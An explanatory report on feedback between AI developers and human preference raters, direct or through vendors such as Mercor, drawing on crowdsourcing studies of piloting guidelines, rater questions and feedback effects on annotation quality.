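# Direct and vendor-mediated feedback between AI developers and human raters

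## Who passes what to whom in a preference-data pipeline

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs from an AI model a person judged better. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent without making it helpful or honest. The developer then pays people to compare the model's outputs and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People still supply a great many of the judgements, but AI models supply a growing share, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about this stage of training.

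Raters are also called labelers, annotators or crowd workers. They work from guidelines, in which the developer explains what a good output is through written instructions and examples. Many raters never deal with the developer, because a vendor recruits, pays and supervises them. Research on crowdsourcing, the practice of giving small tasks to many people online, found that work improves when workers get feedback and can help fix unclear instructions. Most of that research assumed that workers and the people assigning the tasks could talk to each other. Whether its findings apply to a vendor's workforce depends on what developers and raters need to send each other, and on who passes it along.

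### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter that names the wrong company and asks whether it is ready to send. The developer has its model write two outputs. Output A praises the letter, while output B points out the mistake and offers a corrected sentence. A rater reads the prompt and both outputs, applies the guidelines and picks B. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their picks, for instance by majority vote.

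Real tasks often involve more than one click. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a journalist's account based on leaked documents, describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Raters on OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs without ties produced 36 pairs.

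Each pair becomes a training example for the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x. The standard assumption, which goes back to work by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, is that the chance of a rater preferring B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

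P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points for B gives 0.88. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

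When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the reward model already scores B two points above A, the loss is 0.13 and this comparison has little effect on the model. If it scores A two points above B, the loss is 2.13 and the comparison pushes the model strongly toward scoring B higher. The developer averages the loss over all comparisons and adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average.

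In the last step the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that nearly all the same questions about raters arise with this method.

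The loss formula includes the prompt, the outputs and the rater's choice, but not the guidelines. The developer's idea of a good answer therefore reaches the reward model only through the choices of raters who read those guidelines. If raters misread them, the resulting choices can't be distinguished in the data from genuine preferences.

### What travels down and what travels up

The developer sends raters guidelines, examples and corrections. One of the Project Lily guides that Cox saw describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Examples clarify such phrases, typically by showing a few outputs with the developer's verdict and the reason for it. Once work has started, the developer may send corrections to one rater ("B was better here, because A missed the wrong company name") or to everybody, as an amendment to the guidelines.

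What raters send back is less orderly. A rater may ask a question, such as whether warmth counts for more than catching a mistake in a letter. A rater may report confusion without being able to phrase it as a question, for example when two rules seem to conflict or when no rule covers a kind of prompt that keeps appearing. A rater may also understand a rule and object to it because they think it is wrong.

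How seriously a developer should take a rater's objection depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. On the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would, so the designers lose nothing by overruling them. On the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, about the facts or about what a community believes, so ignoring them would be irrational, and an objection can be the most valuable thing a rater sends. On the authority model, a representative group of raters has some standing to decide how the system should behave, whatever the designers think.

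Contractors on Project Lily have instructions to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Slack channels where contractors on OpenAI projects ask one another for advice about other doubts. A colleague may answer quickly, and may well be right, but can't confirm what the developer meant.

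### Recruiting, talking and checking

A developer can use a vendor for at least three separate jobs: finding and hiring the raters, exchanging messages with them, and checking their work. The four arrangements below differ in how they divide these jobs.

| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who talks to raters | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Raters choose from tasks that the developer posts | Developer, through the platform | Developer |
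| Freelancers | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vendor with direct contact | Vendor | Developer, often alongside the vendor | Developer, vendor or both |
| Vendor as only channel | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, with or without later checks by the developer |

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005, was the best-known open marketplace and once had more than 500,000 workers. Organisations posted tasks and approved workers took them, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time for years. For its 2022 preference data, Anthropic recruited the platform's most prolific workers with a "master" qualification. By its own account, it did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. In August 2026, Amazon set 30 September as the platform's permanent closing date, according to TechRadar's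 *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*.

Freelancers are a smaller and steadier group. Anthropic later hired some through Upwork, a site where clients engage individuals. OpenAI's 40 raters for InstructGPT came partly from Upwork and partly from the vendor Scale AI. Chalkidis records that the guidelines for that project changed as it went on, partly in response to feedback. Finding some of the raters through a vendor did not by itself cut them off from the people writing the instructions.

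When the vendor is the only channel between rater and developer, the rater may not know who the developer is. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a woman with the pseudonym Katya. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to an interview with an AI program at the vendor Mercor. Mercor then put her in a Slack channel with several hundred others. Managers there referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later. If Katya had found a gap in the guidelines, she could have told only a Mercor manager.

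Coyne describes checking raters' work by comparing their picks with "gold" labels that the designers made themselves, and by measuring how often raters agree with one another. Vendors and developers also have raters review other raters. Cox reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work and look out for AI-written answers. Their instructions include the line "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", on the grounds that an explanation would help people hide it. The rule is sensible, but it stops reviewers from passing on what they have learned about the work, so a project can check its raters extensively while giving them very little feedback.

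### Guideline errors and random rater errors

A guideline error is a gap, ambiguity or mistake in the guidelines that leads careful raters to the same wrong judgement. In the application letter example, the guidelines might call for warmth but not cover what to do when the warmer output passes over a mistake. Many careful raters may then pick A, the warmer output. A random rater error is a mistake that one rater makes independently of the others, such as accidentally clicking A instead of B at the end of a long shift.

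For most purposes here, "wrong" means picking a different output from the one the developer's own staff would have picked, which is the standard in Coyne's extension model. That standard is less reliable when the rater is an expert and the staff are not.

The loss function treats a slip and a guideline error identically in any single comparison, but their effects differ over thousands of comparisons. Slips favour the warm output on one pair and the blunt output on the next, so they don't consistently favour any feature. As long as most picks are right, the right ones determine which output scores higher, and the slips only narrow the gap. The wrong picks caused by a guideline error consistently favour warmth. Warmth therefore predicts what raters choose, and the easiest way for training to lower the loss is to score warmth higher. More comparisons under the same guidelines strengthen this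 mistake in the reward model, and reinforcement learning then spreads it throughout the language model's outputs.

Raters do not always fit these two categories. One contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Random choices add noise, while deliberately picking the worst output consistently biases the scores in the wrong direction, though only in that person's share of the data. Raters who let a chatbot judge for them are probably a bigger problem, because if many use the same chatbot, their mistakes will be correlated even when the guidelines are faultless. Two of Cox's sources knew of people losing their jobs over AI use, and one claimed to see it "all the time".

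### Who supplies the raters in 2026

More is public about Mercor than about any other vendor. It began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and shifted its business after AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor has a workforce of 30,000 and pays them a total of more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each.

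Its rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Developers may change suppliers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo reports that researchers said Anthropic had tried many data start-ups. When a developer changes vendors, somebody has to pass on the guidelines and whatever the old supervisors had learned about interpreting them, which is harder to write down.

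Vendors now look for lawyers, doctors, writers and people with doctorates to work as raters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to attorneys. According to 凤凰网, the shift came about because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write one. On Katya's first project, people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal, and other workers later in the process reviewed the result.

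A rater who writes criteria is writing part of the guidelines, so guideline errors can now start with raters as well as with the developer. A gap in a lawyer's checklist will affect every answer graded with it, and the developer's staff may not notice the gap because they hired the lawyer for knowledge they lack. This is Coyne's evidence model in practice, and it makes losing an objection before it reaches the developer more damaging.

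How much rating developers keep in house is unknown. 茄子 mentions that large AI companies might build their own capacity, but only as a risk to Mercor's growth.

Developers used to publish more about their raters than they do now. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave the number of raters, where it recruited them, how it screened them, and their age, education and location. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to August 2025, found no further information on hiring, selection or training in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 through GPT-5. Google's first Gemini report refers to the company's best practices for this kind of work but gives no details of how it trained or screened raters. Much of the detail about OpenAI's rating projects in 2026 comes from leaked documents and from contractors who spoke to Cox anonymously.

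Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review. In its Claude 3 documentation, it wrote that outside companies, which it calls "data work platforms", recruit and manage the people who do this work, and it made much the same statement for Claude 4. The vendors therefore seem to supervise raters as well as recruit them, but neither statement specifies whether anyone at Anthropic ever answers a rater's question.

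## Testing guidelines on a few raters first

A guideline error takes the least work to fix before raters have produced any data with it. A developer can give a few raters a small sample of the real task, ask them what was unclear, and rewrite the guidelines before starting the main job. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) describes how to do this, drawing on a workshop with more than 30 project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. Several testers judge the same items independently, and the manager asks those who disagree how they read the guidelines. The manager also checks that the answers they agree on are the ones the project needs, because a guideline error may have misled all of them. One person makes all the changes to keep the rules consistent.

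Researchers seldom report testing their guidelines on a few raters first. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) found that 14 papers, 8.2% of its sample, described using a pilot to improve task instructions, though other teams may have done so without reporting it.

### Four attempts to repair instructions

In crowdsourcing papers, the person who posts a task is called the requester, which is the developer's role in a preference-data project. In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues suspected that requesters caused much of the poor work they complained about. They had seven experienced requesters design three tasks each: sorting ten websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, copying the answers to search queries from eight web pages, and summarising a video. The requesters posted a first version to a small group on Mechanical Turk, read the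 comments and the submitted work, and wrote a revised version. The researchers then randomly assigned workers to the original or the revised version. Without knowing which version the results came from, the requesters preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times.

That result is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test treats 82 choices as independent when they came from only seven people. No requester wrote a second draft without feedback, so part of the gain may come simply from redrafting. Also, 49% of the comments concerned the interface and accessibility of the task, not the wording. The experiment supports piloting and revising together, but it's harder to know how much the clearer instructions contributed.

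A pilot can also miss problems that don't occur in its sample. If a gap in the guidelines affects one prompt in a hundred, a random sample of 50 prompts has about a 40% chance of containing an affected one (1 − 0.99^50). In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) raised this objection to prototype tasks and built a system that lets workers report problems during the main job. They wrote 34 web search tasks and planted 65 ambiguities in them, for example by asking when the Harry Potter film came out without saying which one.

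Some of the 304 workers could ask a question, as long as they also proposed an answer. Others could edit the instructions. In both groups, some workers waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct their answer or edit, while others carried on with their best guess. A baseline group could neither ask nor edit.

| What workers could do | Correct results | Planted ambiguities guessed (of 65) |
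|---|---|---|
| Edit, then wait for the requester | 63.7% | 24 |
| Ask, then wait for the requester | 62.8% | 25 |
| Ask, then carry on | 41.2% | 13 |
| Edit, then carry on | 40.2% | 10 |
| Neither | 39.2% | – |

A quick reply from the requester raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points over the baseline. Asking questions and editing the instructions worked equally well with a reply, but neither helped significantly without one. Manam and Quinn write that waiting for the reply produced 2.5 times more accurate results, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct results was about 1.5 times as high. Workers often noticed an ambiguity but couldn't tell which meaning the requester intended. When they carried on without a reply, their guesses became instructions for later workers, and the wrong guesses cancelled out the benefit of the right ones. The OpenAI contractors who ask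 one another for advice on Slack run a similar risk.

Waiting added little time, as the median task took 173 seconds with it and 136 without. But Manam and Quinn acted as the requesters and had planted the ambiguities, so they knew every answer and could give it within three minutes. Few developers could promise to answer that quickly.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) presents a three-stage method in which workers look for ambiguous images before any labelling begins. First, workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for pictures that make it hard to answer, and give each picture a short tag. The requester then picks some of these pictures and rules on each with a mouse click. Finally, software adds the rulings to the instructions, and different workers label the images.

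The experiment covered six dog-related tasks. For each version of the instructions in each task, nine workers each labelled ten images. Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy was 72% with no examples, 78% with randomly chosen examples, 86% with pictures of the ambiguous cases and 89% with tags without pictures. Workers also applied the rulings to cases that the instructions didn't mention. In a task where toys did not count as dogs, accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100% after workers saw a ruling on robot dogs. Wolves and foxes, which did count in that task, remained difficult, since a clear rule doesn't help much if workers can't recognise the animal.

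When workers saw only random examples, accuracy on the ambiguous images fell to about 42% in two of the six tasks. The majority of nine workers was wrong, so collecting more votes would not have helped. The final 2022 version of *In Search of Ambiguity* describes its results as indicative because the sample was too small for significance tests. Here too, the researchers acted as the requester.

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) presents a tool that helps requesters handle a large volume of reports. Three workers examined each of 300 items and proposed a rule for any item they found ambiguous. Software then grouped the proposals by theme for the requester to read. In a test, eleven students acted as requesters. Each wrote instructions for one task using Sprout and for another using a tool in which they sorted the items without workers' help. Two experts graded the instructions from 1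 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced them. For a task about car images, one expert gave the Sprout instructions an average of 4.0 and the others 2.8, while the second expert gave them 3.2 and 2.0. These differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.11 for both). For a task about travel websites, there was no difference. Bragg and colleagues did not measure whether workers labelled more accurately with the better-rated instructions.

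### A route upward without personal contact

In all four systems, the reports reached someone who knew the task's purpose and could change the instructions. In the prototype-task experiment, requesters read the comments themselves and could rewrite anything. In WingIt, the requester approved or corrected each question and edit. In the three-stage method, the requester ruled on examples and did not change the original text. Sprout's requesters read the grouped proposals and wrote new instructions.

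None of the requesters had to know the workers or talk to them. The workers who found the ambiguous dog pictures took no part in the labelling, so they never saw the rulings applied. Sprout's workers had finished before the requesters started work. WingIt depended on getting an answer from someone with the authority to give it, early enough to affect the work.

A vendor could therefore relay messages during a pilot without undermining it, as long as it forwards the reports to whoever owns the guidelines and returns that person's ruling. This is a prediction, since none of the four experiments had a vendor relaying messages. The prediction is much less favourable if the vendor's staff answer questions themselves. A manager who doesn't know what the developer wants has to guess, as WingIt's workers did, and that guess may then apply to every rater on the project.

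Filtering raters' reports is risky too, because a useful example can look like spam. One worker sent Pradhan and colleagues a photograph of a man as an ambiguous picture of a dog. The researchers took it for spam until they realised that he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. A vendor's manager tidying up reports for a client could easily have deleted it. Another worker tagged a chihuahua "toy dog", which taught the researchers that the phrase also means a small breed and gave them the idea for a new task.

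Vendors on long projects sometimes keep their own notes for training new raters. Tseng and colleagues advise the client's project managers to check these notes, which may otherwise become guidelines that the developer has never read. A developer can also pilot guidelines on its own employees. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM did this to repair guidelines for a vendor's raters. Employees are easy to question, but they may share the developer's assumptions and fill gaps in the guidelines without noticing.

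### Repairing "prefer the more helpful answer"

Suppose the guidelines for a preference-data project contain only the rule "Prefer the more helpful answer". A user asks how long they have to appeal a parking fine in their city. Output A gives a deadline of 60 days, explains the procedure and drafts the appeal. Output B says the model doesn't know the deadline, tells the user to check the notice, and offers to draft the appeal. The city's website gives a deadline of 14 days.

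Raters who don't look up the deadline will probably pick A, because it does more of the work. Some who do look it up may also pick A, since it is the more helpful answer apart from one number. If the pilot records only their choices, the developer sees agreement and may conclude that the rule is clear. It helps to also ask for reasons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared pairs of research reports and had to write down the main factor behind each choice. If one rater in the pilot wrote "A is more complete" and another wrote "A's deadline is wrong", the developer would see that they are applying different rules.

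A rater who can ask questions might write, "A does more for the user, but they would miss the real deadline. Can an answer be helpful if it's wrong?" WingIt would also require the rater to propose an answer, such as "I assumed not, so I chose B", which the developer could confirm with a click.

Replying "choose B" would settle this pair and no other. The success of tags in the dog experiments suggests naming the general case, so the developer might write:

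"Look up any claim the user is likely to act on. If one answer gets such a claim wrong, prefer the other, even if it is shorter or admits to not knowing. Ignore slips that wouldn't change what the user does. If both answers contain a serious mistake, or you can't check the claim within five minutes, flag the pair instead of choosing."

The parking fine would go underneath as an example, with the tag "confident wrong answer".

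The new rule also needs a pilot. Raters may start to reward caution for its own sake and choose an answer of "I'm not sure" over one that is plainly correct. A few pairs like this in the pilot would reveal the problem, and the developer could add that doubt earns no credit when the other answer is right. The developer can then test the revision by giving the old rule to one group of new raters and the revised rule to another, and comparing both groups' choices with those of its own staff.

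Tseng and colleagues distinguish updates, which clarify a rule without affecting earlier work, from modifications, which make some earlier work invalid. This repair is a modification because it reverses the verdict on pairs like the one about the parking fine. The developer has to recheck or discard the judgements made under the old rule. That is a small job after a pilot of 50 pairs, but after 100,000 the developer may be tempted to keep the old rule.

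### How far the findings carry over to preference data

Most tasks in these experiments were short, and the requester usually knew the right answer or could settle it with a click. The parking fine is similar, because somebody can look up the deadline. A style rule such as Project Lily's request for warmth is harder to repair. The developer's own staff may disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, and a rater's question may alert them to this. Getting them to decide is a benefit of a pilot, though it will take longer than three minutes.

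Some disagreement has little to do with how guidelines are worded. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from disagreement rooted in raters' beliefs and experiences. Noise comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and a team can fix it, but the team should record and study the other kind of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of responses on which raters had disagreed. It found that some prompts had two valid readings, and that raters also differed on length, format and when a model should refuse. A developer could get agreement by telling raters to "prefer the shorter answer", but the data would then reflect the developer's preference about length instead of the raters'.

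Whether that is a loss depends on why the developer hired the raters. Under the extension model, in which raters stand in for the designers, it is what the developer wants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by contrast, the researchers told 3,603 raters in five countries, recruited through a vendor, to follow their own opinions. Raters could ask questions during training to clarify the task, but the researchers could not decide for them which output they liked better. Other pairs may be undecidable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't determine which output was preferable.

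It is hard to tell whether the disagreement left after a pilot comes from the guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 samples, with questions and revisions, before five people labelled each item in the main job. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, and the researchers conclude that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement. That doesn't follow, because an unclear rule with two plausible readings splits raters into two groups, and five people in two groups will hardly ever give five different labels. Asking some of the raters how they read the rule would be a better test.

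A pilot also goes out of date, because it tests the guidelines only on the model's outputs at the time. Once training has made confident mistakes rare, raters may mostly see pairs of correct answers, one of them padded, and the repaired rule doesn't cover padding. Guidelines may need revising throughout a project, as InstructGPT's did. A developer that uses a vendor therefore needs to keep receiving raters' feedback after the pilot ends, or run a new pilot whenever the model changes substantially.

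AI models can now do some of the searching. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six language models apply an early draft of some labelling guidelines to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. They scored the models' disagreement on each utterance as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose label c. D is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split three against three, and 1 when each chooses a different label. Experts then labelled cases with high scores and explained their reasoning, and a language model rewrote the guidelines accordingly. Models using the result matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, against 57.8% with guidelines that two experts had refined over six months. Two automatic methods that worked without expert labels produced guidelines that did worse than the early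 draft.

As in WingIt, somebody who knew what the labels were for still had to resolve the unclear cases once they were found. He et al. measured how well language models followed the new guidelines, and people may have trouble with different things. The score also misses any gap that all six models misread in the same way, because D is then 0 and the case looks perfectly clear.

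## Giving raters feedback on their work

Raters make mistakes even with good guidelines, and whoever checks their work will find some of them. Telling a rater about a mistake may teach them something about the task. It may also make them try harder, because they know their work is being checked. Some raters may leave instead, and if most of them are weak raters, the data improve even though nobody has learned anything. Average quality rises in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from the average alone what the feedback did.

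The distinction between teaching raters and removing weak ones matters when a developer works with raters through a vendor. Only someone who knows what the developer wants can teach it to raters. But a vendor can remove weak raters using only a score, which it can calculate from a set of reference labels (judgements made by the developer's staff) without contacting the developer again.

### Product reviews with and without feedback

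Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1.50 to review six products they owned. Everyone first read instructions that covered the main grading criteria and showed good and bad examples. The researchers then assigned workers in turn to three groups. The first group went straight from each review to the next. The second assessed each of their own reviews with a rubric, which included a checklist of statements such as "I compared this product to others". For the third, a member of the research team used a system called Shepherd to fill in the same rubric and add optional comments. Workers received this feedback two reviews later, so feedback on the first review, for example, arrived before they began the third. Workers in the second and third groups could revise each review after it was assessed.

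The expert scored first drafts from all three groups on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing which group a worker was in.

| Feedback | Workers analysed | Average score | Change in score per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Expert assessment | 36 | 6.01 | +0.10 |
| Self-assessment | 20 | 6.35 | +0.25 |

The self-assessment and expert-assessment groups both scored higher than the group without feedback and did not differ significantly from each other. Scores improved steadily under self-assessment (p = 0.001), while the improvement under expert assessment was of borderline significance (p = 0.08). People revised their reviews 56.5% of the time after expert assessment, against 24.8% after self-assessment, and revised reviews scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals. The expert needed about 60 hours over a week to assess everything.

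The evidence for better work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Dow and colleagues report the overall difference as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(2, 102) = 3.02, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of checklist items the expert ticked or in the scores other Mechanical Turk workers gave their reviews.

The analysis covers 105 of the 207 workers who wrote reviews. The researchers excluded 25 for plagiarism, 52 because the expert hadn't assessed their work in time, and 25 for leaving early. Those 25 early leavers all came from the two feedback groups, so a worker without feedback who quit after two reviews could still lower that group's average. Attrition was 78% under self-assessment, 61% under expert assessment and 47% without feedback. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that poor workers may have quit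 when they realised that somebody would assess them, and that their experiment can't separate this effect from learning.

### What self-assessment implies about the source

Workers who assessed their own work without hearing from the expert did at least as well as workers who received the expert's feedback. Twenty people are too few to establish that self-assessment is as good as expert feedback, but the study found no evidence that workers needed a personal message from the person who set the task.

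They did need that person's criteria, which they got from the rubric. A developer could do something similar for preference data by writing a few questions for raters to answer after each choice, such as "Did I check every claim that the user is likely to act on?" A vendor could then run the whole procedure. But if the developer forgot to include factual accuracy, raters would tick every box and repeat the guideline error with more confidence. Self-assessment also gives the developer no information from the raters.

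Self-assessment cannot replace checking. Workers rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated them 6.1, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20.

Asking people to reflect without giving them criteria seems to achieve much less. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of four ways to get Mechanical Turk workers to write difficult reading-comprehension questions. One group had to explain the reasoning behind each question and what made it hard. In a sample of 100 explanations, 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, nearly all of them trivial, like "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Among questions whose answers human readers agreed on unanimously, this group's were no harder for language models than those from workers who wrote no explanations.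 The workers had no particular incentive to write good explanations, so a stricter version might do better.

### Whether workers did better on their own afterwards

When workers can revise their work after feedback, the work can improve even if they haven't learned to do later tasks better. To test whether they have learned, researchers have to give them more tasks without feedback.

In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016) gave feedback to about 240 Mechanical Turk workers who looked at photographs of meals and ticked boxes to show which ingredients contained protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. A dietitian supplied the correct answers. Each worker did five tasks without feedback, ten with it and five more without. Before any feedback, workers correctly ticked or left blank 76% of the boxes.

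| Feedback during the middle ten tasks | Change in accuracy, first five to last five (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Dietitian's answers with explanations | +7.5 |
| Peers' majority verdict on the worker's answer | −0.2 |
| Peers' majority verdict and how many agreed with it | −0.4 |
| Most popular answer among peers | +1.6 |
| All peers' answers and how common each was | +3.0 |

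The dietitian's feedback produced a significant gain, which rose to 11.1 points on five ingredients that kept reappearing. Seeing the full range of peers' answers produced a smaller but still significant gain, and being marked right or wrong by peers produced none.

Peers marked answers poorly because they shared the same misconceptions. Only 4% of the workers who supplied the original answers agreed with the dietitian about nuts, and only 8% about avocado. A majority vote does not correct a shared misconception, just as it does not correct an error in the guidelines. When five peers judged an answer about nuts, their combined verdict was correct 63% of the time.

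The range of answers may have helped because most workers had left something out, and different workers had left out different things. A preference rater has less to gain from it, because learning that seventy per cent of raters chose A doesn't tell them why A might be better unless the raters' reasons are included. Advice from peers can also be more useful than their verdicts. *Crowd Coach* (2018) reports that a system of the same name, which passes short tips between workers, did well in a field experiment.

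Discussing a task with another worker can improve the answers to that task without improving later work done alone. In *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018), Mechanical Turk workers labelled dogs as huskies or malamutes, copied out number plates, or transcribed speech. They answered alone, discussed the task with a partner for up to two minutes, and answered again. Discussion reduced errors on all three kinds of task. For the dogs, a majority vote among people working alone was wrong on about 20% of the images, and adding votes didn't help. After discussion, the figure was about 10%. But when the same people later did more tasks alone, they did no better than workers who hadn't yet discussed anything.

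Ho and Yin then looked for conditions under which the benefit would last, using questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient.

| Added to the discussion | Later solo tasks | Later gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same concept | No |
| Expert's verdict and explanation | Chosen at random | No |
| Expert's verdict and explanation | Same concept | Yes (p = 0.019) |

A follow-up with 494 workers tested whether the discussion had helped them learn. Workers who received expert feedback after working alone made errors on 22.7% of later tasks, compared with 27.3% for those who received it after a discussion. The difference was not significant, and the follow-up found no evidence that discussion helped. Ho and Yin suggest that pairs tended to learn lessons that were too specific. For example, a pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than banana, which is little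 help when the next question compares peanut butter with cream cheese.

For preference data, this suggests that raters who consult one another on Slack may judge the current pairs better without getting better at judging later ones. A correction from the developer should have a longer-lasting effect if it covers the general case, as the revised rule for the parking fine does, and if the rater soon has to apply it again.

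It is unknown how long the effects of feedback last. Mamykina and colleagues, and Ho and Yin, tested later work only within the same short job, whereas preference-data projects can run for months. Dow and colleagues did not measure long-term learning.

### Scores, rewards and effort

Telling raters what percentage they got right takes much less time than explaining each mistake. Hijikata and Ishizaki (2025), in *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, tested this kind of feedback on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Their abstract reports 645 participants, although the numbers for the three groups add up to 845. Workers had to tell two similar flowers apart in 20 photographs and could then choose to do 20 more. The first group received no feedback on their results, the second saw the percentage they had got right, and the third saw the percentage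 and could earn a bonus of 25 yen, on top of the usual 50, for scoring at least 80%.

Seeing their percentage score did not make workers more accurate. Among workers who scored at least 80% in the first round, 85% of those who saw their score went on to the second, compared with 80% of those who didn't. Hijikata and Ishizaki conclude that feedback kept good workers motivated. But their test compared all three groups at once, and the bonus group was very different from the other two. In a direct comparison of those two, a five-point gap would not be significant even if every worker in them had been a high scorer.

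The bonus had a larger effect, mostly by making people leave. With the bonus, 61% of the weaker workers continued, compared with 80% with the percentage alone. Those who stayed averaged 85% in the second round, while the other two groups' weaker workers averaged 79% and 80%. Individual workers' gains did not differ significantly between the groups, so at least part of the higher average probably came from the departure of people who didn't expect to earn the bonus.

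In the group that received no feedback, the weaker workers' scores rose from 64% to 79%, through practice and because people picked out for one bad score tend to score closer to their usual level next time. A vendor that coached its lowest scorers and had no comparison group could easily attribute an improvement of this size to the coaching.

### Removing weak workers

Projects often train raters and select them at the same time. For *HeQ* (2025), a set of Hebrew reading-comprehension questions, researchers gave annotators personal feedback, invited back those who improved and disqualified those who didn't. They found that most annotators' questions improved significantly after several rounds. Combining feedback with selection may be good management, but it makes it impossible to tell how much anyone learned from the feedback.

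Nangia and colleagues combined the two in a more controlled setting. Two of their four groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, graders kept the top 80% of workers and sent them a message that compared their scores with the average and included examples of any ambiguous questions and their best and worst work. Three experts did all the grading in one group, while in the other, experts graded the first round and promoted the best 20% of workers to grade the next two. Of the 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20% reached the final round.

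The researchers wanted questions that people could answer and language models couldn't, so they measured how far the models of the time fell behind people. On questions whose answers human readers agreed on unanimously, the gap for RoBERTa was 7.0 percentage points without intervention, 9.7 with promoted graders and 13.9 with expert graders. For UnifiedQA, a stronger model, the gaps were 2.9, 1.4 and 6.7, respectively. The promoted graders agreed much less than the experts did (0.33 against 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the promoted graders' group, the questions became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, after the only feedback that came from experts.

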